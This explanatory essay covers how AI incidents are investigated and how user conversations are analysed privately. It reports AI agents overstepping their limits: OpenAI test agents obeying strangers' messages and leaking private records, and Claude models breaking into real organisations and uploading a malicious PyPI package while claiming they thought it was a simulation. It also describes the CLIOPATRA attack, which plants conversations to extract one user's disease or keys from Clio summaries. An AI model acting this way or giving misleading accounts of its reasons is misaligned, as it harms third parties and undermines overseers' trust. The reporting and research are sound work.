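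Another difficulty was that about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did most of the reading. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

How far to trust a model's report depends on the kind of claim. If a model identifies the action that posted a certain message, anyone with the transcript can check that point. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times. They could also test their method, by hiding about 139,000 known times one by one and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of these estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

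Claims that something rarely happened are much weaker. The investigators found few signs that the agents had tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. That finding depends largely on models reporting few examples, and a model that overlooked or excused deception would also report few. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the models' errors, but they do not give an overall error rate. To calculate one, people would have to read a random sample of whole transcripts without seeing the models' conclusions, then compare their own conclusions with the models'.

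### How independent the investigation was

Critics object that no other industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI decided whom to admit and set the range of dates. It could redact the report, and it can refuse access after the next incident if it dislikes what the investigators wrote about this one. It also commented on several drafts, and the investigators edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response.

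Even without a fee, METR receives support from AI companies. Donations fund it, but the companies supply it with access and with tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Wijk and colleagues concede much of this in the report. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from admitting outsiders again. These considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their claims and conclusions on the seven questions, and consider OpenAI's openness, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, an excellent precedent.

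This admission is candid, but it does not specify which judgement calls were affected. The report does include facts that OpenAI had little reason to advertise, such as the poor coverage of its first selection. The narrow scope is the more serious limitation, because it excluded questions that the people harmed would probably ask.

Hugging Face might well ask why the tests were running. On 26 June, an agent gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, where agents were already leaving each other messages. On 4 July, their heavy use of the store caused an outage. OpenAI began a security investigation, paused some tests and worked on closing the hole. It switched to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July and approved restarting the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using the new copy to send messages. The investigators' agreed scope did not cover how much OpenAI knew about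 the earlier messages when it approved the restart, or whether its precautions were reasonable. It also did not cover checking OpenAI's own report on the incident, which the investigators did not see before publication.

The scope also kept the investigators from pursuing one possible explanation of the agents' behaviour, because it excluded the effects of training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from strangers on the message board.

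### Anthropic's missed batch

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. It reported that Claude models had reached the internet during hacking exercises and broken into the systems of three organisations. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but the exercises were misconfigured.

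Anthropic had found the three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed a batch, which Anthropic noticed in August while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. That batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system in January 2026, as SecurityWeek (2026) also reported.

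Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, many of which had nothing to do with hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents but no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's guess about which tests had internet access. It still depends on Claude's judgment of transcripts from Claude models, which an outsider could test by reading a random sample of those it cleared.

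Anthropic had the right transcripts but at first drew the wrong conclusion from them. In July it stated that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation, as Claude had written in its reasoning. Anthropic now concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Anthropic changed its view after running experiments. The most worrying incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it carried on in much the same way and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.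 Anthropic also showed tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. The model's belief that it was in a simulation was therefore at best a partial explanation, and Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The experiments had a different result for Claude Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its stated reason seems to have affected what it did. Someone who read only the two transcripts could not have known that one model's reasons were more reliable than the other's. The METR and Redwood investigators could not make the same comparison because they could not run OpenAI's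 internal model.

Anthropic has agreed to give METR more time and wider access than OpenAI first offered. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. METR appears not to have published its findings on the incidents by early November 2026. Its November study concerned the pace of Anthropic's research and is separate from its investigation of the incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

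### If the logs had belonged to users

These were test runs, so no customer had typed the prompts. OpenAI redacted the report mostly to protect its intellectual property, and Anthropic published the whole Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it. But the logs also contained real data. OpenAI's agents had posted private records from Hugging Face on the message board, and Opus 4.7 had downloaded a real company's user data in bulk.

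The same investigation would be much harder to justify if the agents had been customers' assistants. Suppose an attacker had planted instructions in emails and 1,300 people's assistants had followed them, including Anna's, the patient in the earlier example who wanted a second opinion. Giving three outsiders all the full transcripts would disclose her medical history and her sister's. An investigator would have to start with much less, such as the planted email, the agent's next few actions and the time of each, and ask for more only if those left a question open.

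Testing the company's selection would also need a different method. Drawing 100 messages at random from a board used only by agents harms nobody, but a random sample of customers' messages would mostly come from people unconnected to the attack. The investigators could instead draw session numbers at random and have a simple program check whether each session had received the planted email. They would open only the sessions that had received it and were missing from the company's selection.

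Paraphrasing Anna's request would protect her much less than paraphrasing the chain of thought protected OpenAI, because her surgeon would still learn about the second opinion. OpenAI apparently wanted to keep secret how its model reasons, and a paraphrase can hide that.

The redaction summary would have to separate text the company removed to protect its users' privacy from text it removed for its own sake, because a company could cite privacy to remove a passage that mainly embarrassed it. Readers would want to know how much the company removed for each reason and whether either set of removals affected the conclusions. It would also matter who decided what to remove. Under the Court of Justice's procedure, an authority or court would decide, whereas OpenAI decided for itself.

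Investigators might then have more reason to use language models, since a model can search a conversation without any person seeing it. AI companies already use models to summarise their users' conversations for analysts, and sealed computers could in principle run an agreed analysis on transcripts that no investigator opens. But the investigators caught GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes by going back to the transcripts, and if the conversations were private, every such check would expose what someone had said. Investigators could ask the people affected for permission. Some of them, like Anna, would want to know what had happened, and might let an investigator compare the model's summary with their own conversation.

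## Language models that read conversations so that people see only summaries

AI companies that run models over their customers' conversations usually don't want anyone to open the transcripts, whereas the investigators at OpenAI could. One model reads each conversation, other models sort and describe what it found, and an analyst sees only descriptions of large groups of conversations. An operator could use such a system to find out what people were doing when a filter stopped their agents, without any employee reading what they wrote.

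The best-documented example is Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to an update to its announcement page, also titled *Clio* (2024).

### How Clio turns conversations into groups

In a public collection of chats, somebody asked for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing. Clio processes a request like this in five steps:

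1. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and answers a fixed question about it in at most two sentences, such as what the user asked for. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places, contact details and all proper nouns. Here it wrote that the user wanted a caption for a reel about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses.
2. A program converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups.
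3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one person can hold hundreds of conversations on one subject.
4. A larger model reads 50 answers from the group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short title and a two-sentence description. The caption request ended up under "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics".
5. An auditor, also a language model, rates each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). Clio removes those rated 1 or 2.

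Clio then arranges the groups under broader headings for analysts to browse. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost at about $49 for 100,000 conversations.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects were known, Clio put 94% in the correct one of 20 categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. It put 84% of artificial conversations about harmful subjects in the correct category. Reviewers who compared 200 real conversations with the model's answers judged 96% of the answers accurate.

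Anthropic tested privacy by having the auditor rate text from 5,000 real conversations at each stage. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual answers and none of the group descriptions. The zero result depends on the auditor's accuracy. The auditor was right 98% of the time on a test set of 1,237 descriptions, but Anthropic had made the unsafe ones by inserting invented private details, such as names, addresses and financial information. That score is weak evidence that the auditor would notice a person described only by age, sex and illness.

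### Patterns in what a filter blocks

Anthropic has used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. A model read 500,000 conversations and scored each from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was. The researchers then compared the average score for each group of conversations with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly rose together (a correlation of 0.71), and the groups where they diverged pointed to classifier errors.

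The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, programmers with questions about security or networking, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

A job applicant whose résumé the classifier had flagged could learn from this that it wrongly flags many résumés, but not why. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the personal details in a résumé may resemble the material of someone tracking a target. Anthropic could test this by removing the personal details from some of the flagged résumés and running the classifier again.

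The same comparison could show whether a filter treats one group of users worse than another. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of the emails that agents write in English and 6% of those in Portuguese. The gap might reflect a real difference in what people send, so the operator would also need to know how many of the blocked emails were harmful in each language. With Clio, the operator would have to rely on a model's score to estimate this. If the scoring model and the filter both misread the same Portuguese idiom, the comparison would not reveal the error. Tamkin and colleagues found that Clio sorts topics about equally well in 15 languages, but that test did not cover the scores.

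Language is also an easy attribute to study because it is visible in the text. To compare users by religion or health, a model would have to guess these from what people wrote, and the operator would then hold a new sensitive record.

### Questions written by outsiders

In spring 2026 Anthropic let METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies with the tool. Each group wrote questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's sample consisted of sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo.

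The researchers could not read the Claude conversations, so badly worded questions were hard to detect. Anthropic had them practise on WildChat, a public collection of chats where they could compare the answers with the text. But people use the chatbots in WildChat more casually than they use Claude, and some questions that worked there produced misleading groups on the Claude data. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had distorted them.

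The appendix warns in particular against questions that require a judgement about every conversation. If Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running, it might report that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. An operator who asked "Why did the reviewer block this action?" would run the same risk. The model would give a reason for every block, even when the log contains none, and the resulting groups would look like findings about the reviewer.

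The descriptions also tend to be exaggerated. An assistant that agrees with a user may appear under "uncritical sycophancy", partly because Clio's instructions encourage the model to name harmful behaviour clearly. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and the written descriptions to understand what each category contains.

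For blocked actions, the fixed category already exists if the software logs the name of the rule it applied. Ordinary code can count those names, and Clio can group the requests behind them. If Clio found, for example, that 30% of the blocks under "Data Exfiltration" came from employees sending their own payslips to their own private addresses, the company would know which rule to rewrite without learning who had sent what. That conclusion would still depend on the logged rule being the true cause of the blocks.

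Anthropic also withheld or altered some group descriptions because they showed how users had got round its safeguards. This affected between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Vague classifier notices are justified the same way, but in these studies Anthropic told the researchers which groups it had changed and gave a brief reason for each.

### What an attacker could learn from the summaries

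Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could make a system like Clio reveal what one user had said. The attacker adds conversations whose text influences the models that later process them. The researchers attacked a copy of Clio that they ran themselves, so they exposed no real user.

Their targets were 100 artificial medical chats, each giving a person's age, sex and symptoms and a disease in that person's medical history. They mixed these with 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker wanted to learn the disease. The researchers assumed that he knew:

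- the target's age and sex, and one of the symptoms
- the list of possible diseases
- which models the system used and how small a group could be before the system dropped it

An attacker could read the published descriptions and create enough accounts to add his conversations. A friend or relative of the target might know the personal facts. As a baseline, a strong language model given the same facts but no output from Clio guessed the target's disease correctly 22% of the time.

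The table shows the attacker's results when the copy of Clio ran on each of four model families. In the first column, he always answers, guessing when the descriptions don't help. In the second, he answers only when a description appears to contain the target's disease.

| Models running the copy of Clio | Disease correctly named, always answering | Chats on which he answered, if he stayed silent when unsure |
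|---|---|---|
| Claude | 39% | 17% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% |
| Qwen | 81% | 65% |

The second column is more serious. All of those answers were correct with Claude, Llama and Gemma, and 98.4% were correct with Qwen, so the attacker knew when he had succeeded. Claude did best, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude models. The attacker's success rate generally rose when he knew more of the symptoms, and it came close to 100% with Qwen.

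A larger pool of conversations gave more protection. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract 26% of diseases with certainty from a pool of 1,000 chats, 8% from 10,000 and 2% from 100,000. The last figure represents two chats out of 100, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even a few certain exposures are a serious breach, because a privacy promise applies to each user rather than to users on average.

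Across the four families, the attacker confidently extracted the disease from 163 group descriptions. The auditor flagged none of them as a privacy violation and gave more than half its best rating, 5 out of 5. A stronger model in the auditor's role also flagged none. The auditor's justifications were that the descriptions contained no names or places, and that age and sex are common facts. Both points are true, but the combination of details identified the target to anyone who already knew the rest, just as Anna's surgeon would recognise her in a nameless account.

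One could object that Clio's instructions to its models mention names, addresses and similar details, but include no promise to hide a disease. The researchers reply that Anthropic described the whole system as protecting privacy much more broadly. They also ran a version of the test on programming chats that contained an access key, and extracted the key from 56 of 100. Those chats had asked for the key to appear unchanged, which made the task easier. Still, the result matters for agents, whose transcripts often contain passwords that the agent has copied from elsewhere.

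Similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google may have the same weakness, though nobody has published a test of this attack on them. OpenAI's system sorts conversations into fixed labels, and OpenAI publishes only totals covering at least 100 users, which gives a model less chance to write something revealing.

### Anthropic's answer

When the researchers reported the problem, Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk, commented on how feasible the attack was, and listed measures it was exploring, such as better filtering and tighter access. In its August appendix, it answered publicly that planting conversations is possible, "but so difficult that it is far out of proportion to the reward". Anthropic publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the study addressed. A random sample from a very large volume of traffic would also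 have to include the attacker's conversations, and the result would have to get past automated checks and a person who reads every description.

Random sampling is the strongest of these defences. If a study uses one conversation in every 1,000, the target's conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included, whatever the attacker plants.

Annamalai and colleagues answered in the October version of their paper that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, would know a study's design and could act on that knowledge. They also cited Anthropic's own report as evidence that malicious actors already feed very large numbers of conversations into Claude. In the pilot, Anthropic relied on its review of study designs to stop a dishonest researcher, and its threat model does not cover one who also plants conversations.

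Anthropic had also commissioned a privacy audit from Imperial College London. For two weeks, the auditors tried to identify users from the descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish, but identified nobody. They traced one group to a popular open-source project because its description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic does not count this as a breach, since many unrelated people use the project, but it plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially. The auditors worked from finished descriptions, so the audit provides no evidence about planted conversations.

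These defences depend on Anthropic's size. A company that analyses every session of its 300 employees can't protect them through random sampling, and its pool of sessions is closer in size to the experiment's 1,000 chats than to Anthropic's traffic. A colleague may also know a lot about the target and about what the company analyses.

### A limit that can be proved

In *Research highlight*, a post on his blog *Ted is writing things*, the privacy consultant Damien Desfontaines argues that systems that claim to protect privacy, such as Clio, should meet the same standard as new encryption methods. Nobody takes a new encryption method seriously until its designers state what an attacker can do and show that the method withstands it. He accepts that Clio may be safe enough in practice, partly because he believed Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic has since published the descriptions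 from the pilot.

Differential privacy meets his standard. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change a published result. Let x be a set of conversations, and let x′ be the same set with one conversation added or removed. Let M be the system that produces the report. M includes some randomness, so it can produce different reports from the same data. Let E be any set of possible reports, for example all those that mention second opinions. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair x and x′ and every E,

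Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here e is about 2.718. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a tighter limit, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for the limit to fail, such as one in 100,000.

Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and that a report made without Anna's conversation has a 1% chance of mentioning patients who hide a second opinion from their surgeon. Including her conversation can raise that chance to at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. If her surgeon thought there was a 50% chance that her conversation was in the data, reading the mention could raise his estimate to at most 73%, because it can multiply his odds by no more than 2.718.

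The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At ε = 25 the multiplier is about 72 billion, so a 1% chance could become a certainty. The limit also weakens if Anna has several conversations on the subject. With three, the multiplier at ε = 1 is e³, or about 20, so a 1% chance could become 20%.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built Urania, a system at Google that produces descriptions like Clio's under this limit. It also groups conversations by similarity, but it adds random noise to the centres of the groups. It then counts the conversations in each group, adds noise to the count and skips the group if the noisy count is below a minimum. With ε = 1 for this step, the noisy count differs from the true count by at most one about 80% of the time. For each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania also adds noise to the keyword totals.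 Another model writes the description from the most frequent keywords alone.

That last model never sees a conversation or a summary of one. Clio relies on its models to follow an instruction to leave out private details, whereas Urania's guarantee would hold even if its models ignored their instructions, because the guarantee comes from the noise and the five-keyword limit.

The privacy guarantee makes Urania's descriptions less detailed. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private copy of Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. In the table, ε is the sum of the values for all of Urania's steps, and the last column does not account for δ.

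| Setting | Total ε | Topics preserved | Highest value a 1-in-10,000 chance could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | unlimited | 91% | 100% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 100% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 100% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 30% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 1.5% |

At the strictest setting, the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. The noise misplaces many of the group centres, so some attract no conversations. Liu and colleagues could not determine which topics disappeared, but they suspect that the method systematically loses certain kinds of conversation. This would matter to anyone using the method to look for unfair blocking, because the lost topics might come from the people the filter treats worst.

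When a language model compared Urania's surviving descriptions with those from the non-private system, it chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But when a model rated each description on its own, both systems averaged under 1.4 out of 5.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania, deliberately putting it at a disadvantage by using the diseases themselves as its keyword list. When the attacker answered only if he felt sure, he had always been right against Clio. Against Urania running Claude models, he was right 65% of the time at ε = 50 and 48% at ε = 25, but with Qwen at ε = 50 he was still always right. The formula guarantees almost nothing at values this high. The improvement came from the noise, which sometimes put an unrelated disease into a description, so the attacker could no longer trust what he read. The researchers chose these values mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor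 and did not test the stricter ones in the table, where the attack should do worse. One of the researchers, Peter Kairouz of Google, also helped design Urania.

Google has begun to use the method. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applies it to image requests to Google's Gemini models. *SHIP* (2026) proposes a newer method with the same kind of guarantee and compares it with Urania, among others.

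### Why Anna's block would not appear

None of these systems could explain a single decision to the person it affected. Suppose the company behind Anna's assistant uses a system like Clio to group the 100,000 actions blocked in one month, and each group must include at least 50 accounts. Twelve people, including Anna, complained that the software had recorded that no approval existed, even though each of them had named the file and the recipient in a message to the assistant.

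If the twelve form their own group, the system drops it, and the company's report contains nothing about them. More probably, the system groups them with 288 other people whose assistants tried to send medical files to outside clinics and who really had not approved the message. The model that writes the description reads 50 of the 300 summaries, about two of which will come from the twelve, and is instructed to describe what most of the group has in common. It might write: "Users asked the assistant to send medical files to outside clinics. The software blocked the messages because the users had not approved them." That is accurate for 96% of the group, but it is wrong about whether the twelve had approved their messages, which is the point Anna disputes.

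If the company lowered the minimum to ten accounts, the twelve might appear as a separate group, and its description might mention patients seeking a second opinion before an operation. Anna's surgeon would then have far fewer people to consider. Anthropic is moving toward higher minimums, but even a high minimum does not always hide a small number. In an example from the appendix, 70% of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29% show medium, so anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration.

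Differential privacy by definition limits how much a report can depend on any one conversation, and an explanation of Anna's block would have to depend on hers. If a report made without her conversation had a 1% chance of mentioning a case like hers, then with ε = 1, at least 97 out of 100 reports that included her conversation would still contain nothing about such a case.

A pattern can still help Anna argue her case. If the company reported that users successfully appeal 40% of blocks on medical files, she would have a good reason to ask for a second look at hers. The expert in CK's case wanted other people's credit scores for a similar purpose, which totals could partly serve without revealing anyone's record. But Anna could not learn from the 40% figure whether her own block was a mistake.

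The same limit applies to the rare events that matter most to an operator. Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic searches for people who break its rules, it therefore uses a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes or the auditor. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that the company can link this version's results to individual accounts, and that only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Some of those staff can then read the flagged conversations.

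## The court order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations

News publishers suing OpenAI refused an arrangement similar to the one analysts accept when they use a tool like Clio, which shows them only summaries. OpenAI offered to search a sample of ChatGPT conversations, hand over the matches and describe the rest with statistics. The publishers wanted all 20 million conversations in the sample, with identifying details removed, and two federal judges in New York agreed with them.

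The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news organisations joined later. They claim that OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models, and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces the articles in its answers. The second claim made users' conversations evidence, and the publishers wanted to see what ChatGPT had written in them. They faced the same difficulty as a user who wants to know why software blocked her agent, because the party under scrutiny held the records and proposed to choose which ones they saw.

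### An order to stop deleting

A preservation order requires a party to keep material that may become evidence. OpenAI opposed one in January 2025, arguing that it was disproportionate to the case and conflicted with the company's data retention rules, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. On 13 May, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep, separately, all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. She refused to reconsider three days later (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

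Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, left the order in place in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete conversations because they might be using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. That inference gives little indication of how many such users there were, and the order also covered everyone who deleted a conversation for ordinary reasons. The justification for the order is that a court can release stored evidence later but can't recover what a company has erased.

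OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025 by agreement between the parties, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside.

### Searches run by OpenAI

OpenAI stores tens of billions of conversations in compressed form. It told the court that it would have to decompress all of them to find every mention of The New York Times, so the two sides agreed to use a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then 120 million, and settled for the 20 million that OpenAI had offered. In August 2025 the publishers chose the conversations from a list that gave details such as dates but no text. OpenAI therefore had less control over this sample than over the first logs it gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, which it had selected through its own searches.

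In October the publishers asked for the whole sample and accused OpenAI of going back on an agreement to supply it. OpenAI replied that it had agreed only to search the sample. In a brief to Stein, OpenAI (2025) proposed using n-gram matching and search terms agreed by the parties, such as the names of newspapers, then handing over the conversations found. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a program could, for example, search ChatGPT's answers for every eight-word run in an article.

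The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of the 20 million conversations, or 200 to 1,200, would be relevant to their articles. For the rest, OpenAI proposed using classifiers, programs that label each conversation by type. These would let the publishers learn, for example, what share of conversations concerned the news without reading any of them.

According to Bloomberg Law, the publishers wanted their experts to study how ChatGPT drew on news content and how often it attributed made-up statements to news outlets. Searches can miss examples of both. If ChatGPT falsely told a user that the Daily News had reported a mayor's resignation, n-gram matching would find nothing, because no article contains those words. A search for the paper's name would find the conversation, unless the user and ChatGPT had both called it only "the local paper." Both methods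 could also miss a close paraphrase of a real article. To learn what the searches miss, an expert would have to read some of the conversations they did not return.

The publishers also objected that agreeing on searches would expose their "work product", meaning their lawyers' preparation for the case. A list of search terms shows the other side what the lawyers suspect. OpenAI answered that both sides had used the same methods elsewhere in the case without this complaint, and that no plaintiff had explained why OpenAI's proposal would not work.

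OpenAI also had a precedent. In a 2021 case against Noom, a weight-loss company, a judge in the same district refused to give the plaintiffs every customer chat and ordered search terms to find the relevant ones. The judge wanted to avoid exposing irrelevant personal details, such as customers' anxieties about food.

### Why the judges ordered the whole sample

On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million conversations. She found that OpenAI had not explained why its users needed more protection than they already had. On 3 December she refused to reverse the order.

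Her December decision dealt with relevance first. Conversations that reproduce an article support the publishers' claim, but conversations about other things can also be evidence because OpenAI relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Fair use depends partly on whether the copy harms the market for the original. OpenAI argues that people overwhelmingly use ChatGPT for purposes unrelated to the publishers' work, and the unrelated conversations are evidence for or against that. Wang distinguished the Noom case because here the whole sample was relevant.

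This reasoning is sound on relevance, but it doesn't establish how much the publishers needed to read. Classifier labels might have been enough to show that most conversations concern recipes or homework. OpenAI accepted that the unrelated conversations had some relevance but argued that this could not justify handing over their full text.

Wang called the privacy concerns of OpenAI's users sincere but pointed to three protections. The parties had reduced the number of conversations from tens of billions to 20 million, OpenAI was de-identifying them, and a protective order covered them. A protective order limits who may see the material that parties exchange in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. It typically lets the lawyers and their experts read the material but not publish it.

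OpenAI argued that each protection was inadequate, starting with the sample, which it said was still enormous. The de-identification removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but OpenAI had not designed it to remove medical details, finances or confidential source code. The company pointed out that when AOL published the searches of 650,000 users without their names in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them. Against the protective order, OpenAI cited an appeal court's ruling on wiretapped calls, which held that such an order was insufficient because it does not prevent the initial disclosure to the opposing side.

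OpenAI also pointed out that Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its staff's conversations with a tool built on OpenAI's models. The situations differ because the Times had invoked the legal privilege that protects reporters, which most ChatGPT users could not claim. But OpenAI said Wang's orders did not explain why private details deserved protection in the newspaper's logs and not in those of people outside the case.

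Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, writing that they were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. District judges apply this lenient test to magistrate judges' decisions on evidence, and it did not require Stein to ask whether he would have chosen the same solution. He found that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to take the path least burdensome to users' privacy, and that Wang did not have to explain why she had rejected the searches.

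Stein accepted that Wang had reasonably weighed privacy against relevance, but neither judge gave a detailed account of what OpenAI's searches would have missed. A later court could therefore distinguish the case if the party offering a selection showed that it would answer the question. The EU's procedure for business secrets would also allow a compromise, because an authority reads the disputed material and decides how much the other side sees.

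### What the users could do

Users had very little say in the disclosure. OpenAI told Stein that they had no opportunity to object, and Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) complained that nobody had asked or notified them. At least one user tried to join the case in June 2025 to contest the preservation order, but Wang refused the request. A user who deleted a conversation while that order was in force could not make OpenAI erase its copy.

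The users' privacy therefore depended on arguments from a company that had its own reason to limit the evidence. OpenAI's arguments about medical details and source code were good, but a judge could reasonably suspect them because they also helped its defence. A lawyer appointed to speak only for the users could have made the same arguments without that conflict of interest, and might also have asked for arrangements OpenAI had less reason to want, such as letting the publishers' experts run their own searches while a neutral person removed private passages from the results.

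### The dispute over the redactions

In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations in addition to the 20 million, all from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes the 88 million as "recently discovered" and adds that the parties were to discuss privacy protections in a confidential settlement conference.

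On 9 July the publishers asked the court to impose sanctions on OpenAI. They allege that it deleted conversations it should have kept, and that for two years it concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's answers for their articles. Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI* reports that the publishers rely on testimony an OpenAI employee gave in April, but that the public version of their filing does not show what he admitted. She writes for the Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

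*OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, also summarises filings in which the publishers complain about the de-identification. They allege that it made billions of redactions that hid the names of news outlets and journalists and made the logs hard to search. This could happen without any intent to obstruct, because a program that removes people's names will also remove a reporter's byline unless it is set to keep it. Either way, if a user asked for a summary of a named reporter's article in a named paper and the software deleted both names, a search for either name would not find the request.

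OpenAI has since used the sample to support its own case. In a brief of 23 October 2026, it stated that its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or about one per 833,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This figure is not directly comparable with the publishers' earlier estimate of 200 to 1,200 conversations, which covered more than word-for-word copies. OpenAI added that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates. If so, the figure is far more credible than if it rested on OpenAI's expert alone, though the redactions would have affected every search of the same text.

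In August, OpenAI opposed the publishers' request for sanctions, which could bar it from relying on the sample at all, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026). The court does not appear to have ruled on that request by early November. Both sides have also asked Stein to decide the main copyright questions without a trial, and the publishers were still waiting for his ruling on 2 November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

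### When a selection is enough

If the publishers had accepted OpenAI's searches, they could have tested them by reading a random sample of the conversations OpenAI held back, but the sample would have had to be very large. A reader who checks n random conversations and finds none that are relevant can be 95% confident that the relevant share is below about 3/n. Reading 3,000 conversations and finding nothing would therefore show that fewer than 0.1% of the remainder were relevant. But 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000 conversations, many times more than the publishers expected to exist. To show that the searches had missed fewer than 200, they would have had to read about 300,000.

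A small random sample therefore can't verify a search for something so rare. The publishers could have tested OpenAI's search better by running their own searches over all 20 million conversations and opening only the matches. They could have done this on OpenAI's computers without taking a copy, provided that OpenAI could not see their search terms and had not removed the words they were looking for. This would have protected most users much better than the order did, but it would still have missed the paraphrases and inventions that no search term catches.

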